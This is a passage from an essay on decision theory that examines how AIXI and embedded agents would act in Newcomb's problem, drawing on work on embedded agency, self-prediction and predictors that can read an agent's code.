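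In both papers, the game gives the predictor access to the agent's policy. Rewards in Bell and colleagues' model depend on the policy as well as the action, and Aryal and colleagues' predictor reads the policy directly. If no predictor has any information about the agent, the rewards can't depend on its policy in this way. The nearest case in the 2026 experiment is an accuracy of 0.5, where the forecast is a coin toss. One-boxing then earns $5 on average and two-boxing $6. A learner that tries each option often enough will learn to take both boxes, which is now the best policy as well as the ratifiable one.

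However, this sort of ignorance is hard to maintain when the game is repeated. Bell and colleagues point out that an environment that can't work out an agent's probabilities from its code can estimate them by sampling. Nobody can run the all-powerful agent to get samples, but its earlier games provide them. A predictor that has watched it take one box a thousand times doesn't need a hypercomputer to guess what it will do next. Strong inaccessibility therefore requires that the predictor not see those games either.

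### Whether a repeated game is the same problem

Two-boxers can reply that none of this shows what a player should do in Newcomb's problem, which is about a single choice. Neal rules out any wish to influence later forecasts, and adds that this probably means nobody may play twice. The reply is decisive if the predictor relies on past choices, because taking one box then builds the agent's reputation. Like precommitment, reputation gives even a CDT agent an ordinary reason to take one box.

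Repeated play is less decisive where the agent learns a correlation. Kosoy argues that a player that knows the predictor will be right the first time must have learned this somehow, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn. It would then have learned that one-boxing brings the money. But it might instead have learned how the predictor works, and concluded that the boxes' contents are settled before it chooses.

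Practice games for play money let AIXI learn without building a reputation. Suppose it plays a thousand of them for no reward and sees what is in each box, and the predictor never bases a prediction on its practice choices. AIXI then gives up nothing by trying one box. If the contents match its choices every time, programs that link the contents to its choice may dominate its mixture by the time it plays once for real money, and it will take one box. A CDT agent that had watched the same practice games but was sure that the contents were already fixed would take both. If the predictor filled the opaque box at random in the real game, AIXI's training would cost it the $1,000 in the other box.

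## Whether the verdict carries over to agents inside the world

Every player who could actually face Newcomb's problem, human or machine, is part of the world that contains the boxes. Much of the argument for two-boxing depends on the agent being outside that world, so those parts of it don't apply to such a player.

### What an embedded agent loses

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant compare two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head, so he can work out what any sequence of button presses would do. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is this kind of agent. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than the world she acts in and is made of the same sort of parts. She has no clean boundary through which all her actions and observations pass,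 and she can reason about and change herself.

Newcomb's problem arises for Emmy because her world is much larger than she is and has room for copies of her and for predictors with good models of her. Alexei's game has no room for a copy of him. If Emmy has copies, it is unclear whether she should decide as if she were choosing for them too.

| Premise of the two-boxing argument | Agent outside the world | Embedded agent |
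|---|---|---|
| No program in the world could carry out its computation | True by assumption | False if the world is computable, since the agent is then a program itself |
| No predictor can access its computation | A further assumption | True only if nobody happens to have examined, copied or modelled it |
| The predictor acts before the agent chooses | True | True |
| Both boxes pay $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box holds | True | True |

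An agent inside the world can also be less sure that its choice doesn't cause the contents of the boxes. If the world is computable, the agent can't argue that it is uncomputable and therefore not the predictor's simulation. Even a small probability that it is the simulation can lead causal decision theory to recommend taking one box.

In a world that isn't computable, an embedded agent might have a halting oracle, but a predictor in the same world might have one too.

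### Knowing one's own choice

To compare two options, an agent has to work out what would happen under each, including the one it won't take. Alexei can do this by trying each action as an input to the game. Emmy's choice is a fact about her world, and if she knows what she will choose, the other option is impossible.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the trouble with the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill looks for proofs about what each choice would bring. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If the agent proves S, it takes the $5. The first half of S is then true, and so is the second, because an if-statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. A proof of S would therefore make S true. By *Löb's theorem*, a system that can prove this about S can also prove S, so an agent that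 searches for long enough takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the obvious repair, keeping the agent slightly unsure of what it will do, doesn't help if the doubt is of the wrong kind. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Turning right would then be evidence of damage, so the agent would expect bad results from it. It would be a mistake for the agent to keep turning left for that reason.

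In Newcomb's problem, this kind of doubt would favour taking both boxes. Suppose the predictor has read the agent's design and knows what the agent will do when it works properly, but can't foresee faults. If the agent also knows its design, and thinks that only a fault could make it act differently, then its act carries no further information about what is in the box. An agent built to take one box would expect $1,000,000 from working properly and $1,001,000 from a fault that made it take both, so EDT would rank the fault higher. EDT can therefore recommend taking both boxes even when the agent is embedded and entirely readable by the predictor. FDT would recommend taking one, because it evaluates what the design should output.

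### Hoang's impossibility theorem

An agent whose beliefs others can read faces a more general difficulty. Hoang calls a decision counterfactually bad if the agent's own beliefs give another option a higher expected reward. According to Hoang's Theorem 1, there is a decision problem with *n* options in which any agent with imperfect knowledge of its own choice assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to making a counterfactually bad one.

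In the proof, the player takes one of *n* opaque boxes. The predictor has the player's data and prior, so it can calculate the probability the player assigns to taking each box. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is no greater than 1/*n*. The predictor puts a reward of 1 in the first box whose probability is no greater than 1/*n* and leaves the others empty. The player knows the procedure and can work out where the reward is. But it assigns a probability of at most 1/*n* to taking that box, so it must think it will probably take an empty one.

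With three boxes and probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the reward goes in the second box, and the player expects to miss it 70% of the time. The player can't do better by taking this into account beforehand, because the predictor uses whatever probabilities the player ends up with. The two-box version closely resembles the game with boxes P and Q, in which the predictor puts the money wherever it expects the player not to look.

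Hoang explains that AIXI escapes the theorem because its framework doesn't let rewards depend on its policy, or on how uncertain it is about its own choice. If *X* is a decision and *p* and *q* are any two probabilities of making it, the framework assumes that

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid X,\ P(X)=p] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid X,\ P(X)=q].$$

Some Newcomb predictors violate this equation. If the probability that the predictor fills the box equals the player's probability of taking one box, one-boxing earns an average of $900,000 for a player who had a 90% chance of one-boxing and $100,000 for a player who had a 10% chance.

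AIXI therefore escapes the problem because of how its framework evaluates policies, not by outwitting the predictor. The framework fixes the environment first and then compares how well policies do in it, so it cannot express that a different policy would have met a different forecast. Hoang thinks this is unrealistic for embedded agents, since something else in the environment could analyse them and exploit the analysis.

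But the theorem isn't an argument for taking one box. In the *n*-box game, the player does badly by doing whatever it expects to do, whereas in Newcomb's problem a player can be nearly certain of its choice and still think that choice is best. Hoang finds that this is true of both two-boxers who think the predictor knows no more than they do and one-boxers who think it knows almost everything.

### Agents that the environment can read and run

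*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves the agent into its environment in two stages. The first stage is a *space-embedded* agent, whose code and memory are in the environment, where other things can read and rewrite them. A separate device with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At each step the code proposes its successor, but the environment determines what the successor is.

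Such an agent can be uncomputable and yet have no privacy at all. For every agent of this kind, Orseau and Ring point out, some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. Unlimited computing power is no defence, because the environment only has to recognise the code. (One-boxers would call this game unfair, since it doesn't matter how the agent behaves.)

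A *space-time-embedded* agent also depends on the environment to run its code, so it can't have more computing power or memory than the environment offers. Let π*ₜ* be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step *t*, *u* the utility, γ*ₜ* the weight on that step, and ρ a probabilistic model of the world. The value of a history is then

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big],$$

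and the best agent is the initial program π₁, up to some maximum length, for which *V*(π₁) is greatest.

The equation has no separate term for actions, because whatever the agent does is part of how the world unfolds. It has only one maximisation, over initial programs, whereas AIXI's formula has one at every step. Orseau and Ring conclude that the only genuine choice belongs to whatever writes the initial program, such as a team of programmers.

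They don't discuss Newcomb's problem, but if a 99% accurate predictor examines the program after the programmers have installed it, the best program according to their equation takes one box. A causal decision theorist could agree, because here the program causes the forecast. If the predictor acted before anyone wrote the program, the answer would depend on whether, under ρ, the program is evidence about earlier events, and the programmers would face the dispute between CDT and EDT themselves.

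### What joint AIXI can and can't learn

Wyeth and Hutter change the agent's beliefs but keep it outside its environment. Their agent, joint AIXI, treats its choice as evidence about what is in the box. It is still outside the environment because it is uncomputable, while the hypotheses it considers are computable.

Joint AIXI's trouble with the environment that returns each action as a reward comes from a theorem about Solomonoff's mixture *M*. There is an infinite sequence of bits, *x*, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, but *M* never becomes permanently confident of the pattern:

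$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} M(x_{2n} \mid x_1 \ldots x_{2n-1}) < 1.$$

Here the odd bits stand for actions and the even bits for rewards. Wyeth and Hutter infer that joint AIXI's mixture does not *dominate* AIXI's, meaning that there is no positive constant *c* such that joint AIXI's mixture always assigns the percepts at least *c* times the probability that AIXI's does. Such a constant normally guarantees that a mixture learns, because it limits the mixture's total prediction error. They conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate joint AIXI's either.

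The rescaling that lets joint AIXI learn deterministic environments repairs a flaw in *M*. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities that *M* gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Dividing by their sum corrects this:

$$\hat{M}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{M(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{y} M(y \mid x_{<t})}$$

The result holds whatever actions the agent takes, but whether anything similar is true in random environments is an open question.

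Wyeth and Hutter don't consider a Newcomb predictor. The result for deterministic environments implies that joint AIXI would learn to predict the outcomes of the choices it made if it played a long series of games against a predictor that was always right. But it might never learn what the other choice would have brought, just as AIXI might not after its twenty empty boxes.

They think more highly of *reflective AIXI*, which uses an oracle that answers questions about machines with access to the same oracle. This puts the agent and its possible environments on the same level of computability. A predictor with the oracle could run the agent, so even weak inaccessibility would fail. But reflective AIXI still treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment, so it has no more reason than AIXI to take one box, even though its world could contain a copy of it.

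### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues combine both changes. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a *universe*, which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent weighs these hypotheses much as joint AIXI does, but its hypotheses include universes that contain agents like itself. If the real universe is among these hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth about the world and its own behaviour.

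The main example is the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a game between two copies of one agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent defects. In a repeated version, the agent cares only about the current round and starts with a probability α that the other player is an exact copy. Otherwise the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. After *k* rounds in which both have defected, the agent cooperates if

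$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1+m_k},$$

where *mₖ* is the prior probability that a policy would have defected in all *k* rounds. This is exactly the point at which the agent thinks that it is more likely than not to be facing a copy. If *mₖ* is 0.1, α has to be above 1/11, or about 9%. Since matching moves are evidence of a copy, two agents can start by defecting and later switch to cooperation for good.

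Meulemans and colleagues connect such similarities with "Newcomb-like" problems in a footnote, but their worked examples involve other players, not a predictor with boxes. The same calculation works for Newcomb's problem. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent with probability *c*, and otherwise fills the box independently of the agent's choice, the copy has the same effect as any other leak of information, so the agent takes one box if *c* is above 0.001. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the corresponding probability must be above 0.5 for the agent to cooperate, because defecting gains much more relative to the value of cooperation.

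An agent like this can be wrong about the link between its choice and the boxes' contents and never find out. Suppose a predictor knows nothing about the agent and puts the million in every stranger's box. An agent convinced that the contents match its choice takes one box and finds the million, as it expected, so it never learns that taking both would have paid $1,001,000. Meulemans and colleagues warn of a more damaging version, in which the agent regards any departure from its usual policy as a sign that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

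### Whether growing power leads to two boxes

Even if no real agent is like AIXI, someone might argue that real agents approach it as they become more powerful. On this view, fewer and fewer predictors can anticipate an embedded agent's choice. Eventually the agent can outcompute all of them, and then it should choose as the outside agent does.

This argument treats power and inaccessibility as the same thing. In a series of CDT agents, each could have twice the computing power of the one before while following the same published decision rule. A predictor who has read the rule can use the short proof from dominance to foresee that every agent will take both boxes, so its accuracy doesn't fall toward 50.05% as the agents' computing power grows. The series approaches an agent with unlimited power whose choice is still easy to foresee.

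| | Predictor has useful information | Predictor has none |
|---|---|---|
| Agent far more powerful than the predictor | An advanced AI with a published decision rule | AIXI under strong inaccessibility |
| Agent far less powerful than the predictor | A person who has filled in a long questionnaire | A simple program that nobody has examined |

EDT's advice depends on the column and not on the row.

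Observers who are no cleverer than an agent often know things about it because they have more data. Hoang suggests that a philosopher who had put Newcomb's problem to generations of students might become remarkably good at predicting the next class. Large institutions also hire outside auditors to find out how the institutions make decisions.

A powerful agent could make itself hard to predict by guarding its code, destroying its records, or basing its choice on a calculation too long for anyone else to finish. But it would have little reason to do so in this game, because a predictor that can't tell what an agent will do may well leave the opaque box empty. An embedded agent that can rewrite itself would do better to become an obvious one-boxer before the predictor examines it, as even CDT advises. Growing power might therefore produce more one-boxers, at least among agents that learn about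 the game in time.

An embedded agent also can't easily become certain that it is inaccessible. However powerful it is, it is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of everything that might have information about it. Even a small doubt can be enough for EDT to favour one box.

### One rule or two

Meulemans and colleagues think CDT is correct for an agent that is truly separate from what it is modelling. Such an agent intervenes from outside, so it is right to imagine setting its action freely. An embedded agent's decision is one more event in the universe, and the agent will make worse predictions if it ignores what that decision reveals. On this view, embedded agents should take one box, and people who take both are reasoning as if they were Alexei. This is a somewhat appealing diagnosis of the old dispute, since the dominance argument does treat the player as someone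 acting from outside on a world that is already settled.

Neal would apply a single theory, CDT, everywhere. Its recommendations differ between statistical predictors and simulators only because the choice has different effects in the two cases. If the predictor ran several unreliable simulations, the best option might even be to choose at random. The player doesn't have to settle whether it is embedded before it knows which theory to use. Aryal and colleagues think that neither of the two standard rules captures the causal structure of the problem.

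I think Neal is right to demand a single theory, whether or not that theory should be CDT. An agent may not know whether it is inside or outside the world that contains the boxes, and it still needs some way of choosing. A theorem by Meulemans and colleagues also suggests that insiders and outsiders don't need separate rules. They prove that if their self-predicting agent has a prior that treats its policy and its environment as independent, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that takes its actions to come from outside. An outsider that knew it had no link to the box could therefore follow their evidential rule and still take both boxes. But a Solomonoff prior over universes always contains some link, so the agent would need a different prior or good evidence of its isolation.

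Being inside the world makes links between an agent and its predictors common, but it doesn't guarantee one in any particular game. If no predictor has any information about an embedded agent, and the agent knows this, it should take both boxes according to CDT, EDT and FDT. The original dispute over one box or two can still arise for an agent outside the world if a predictor has read its equation.
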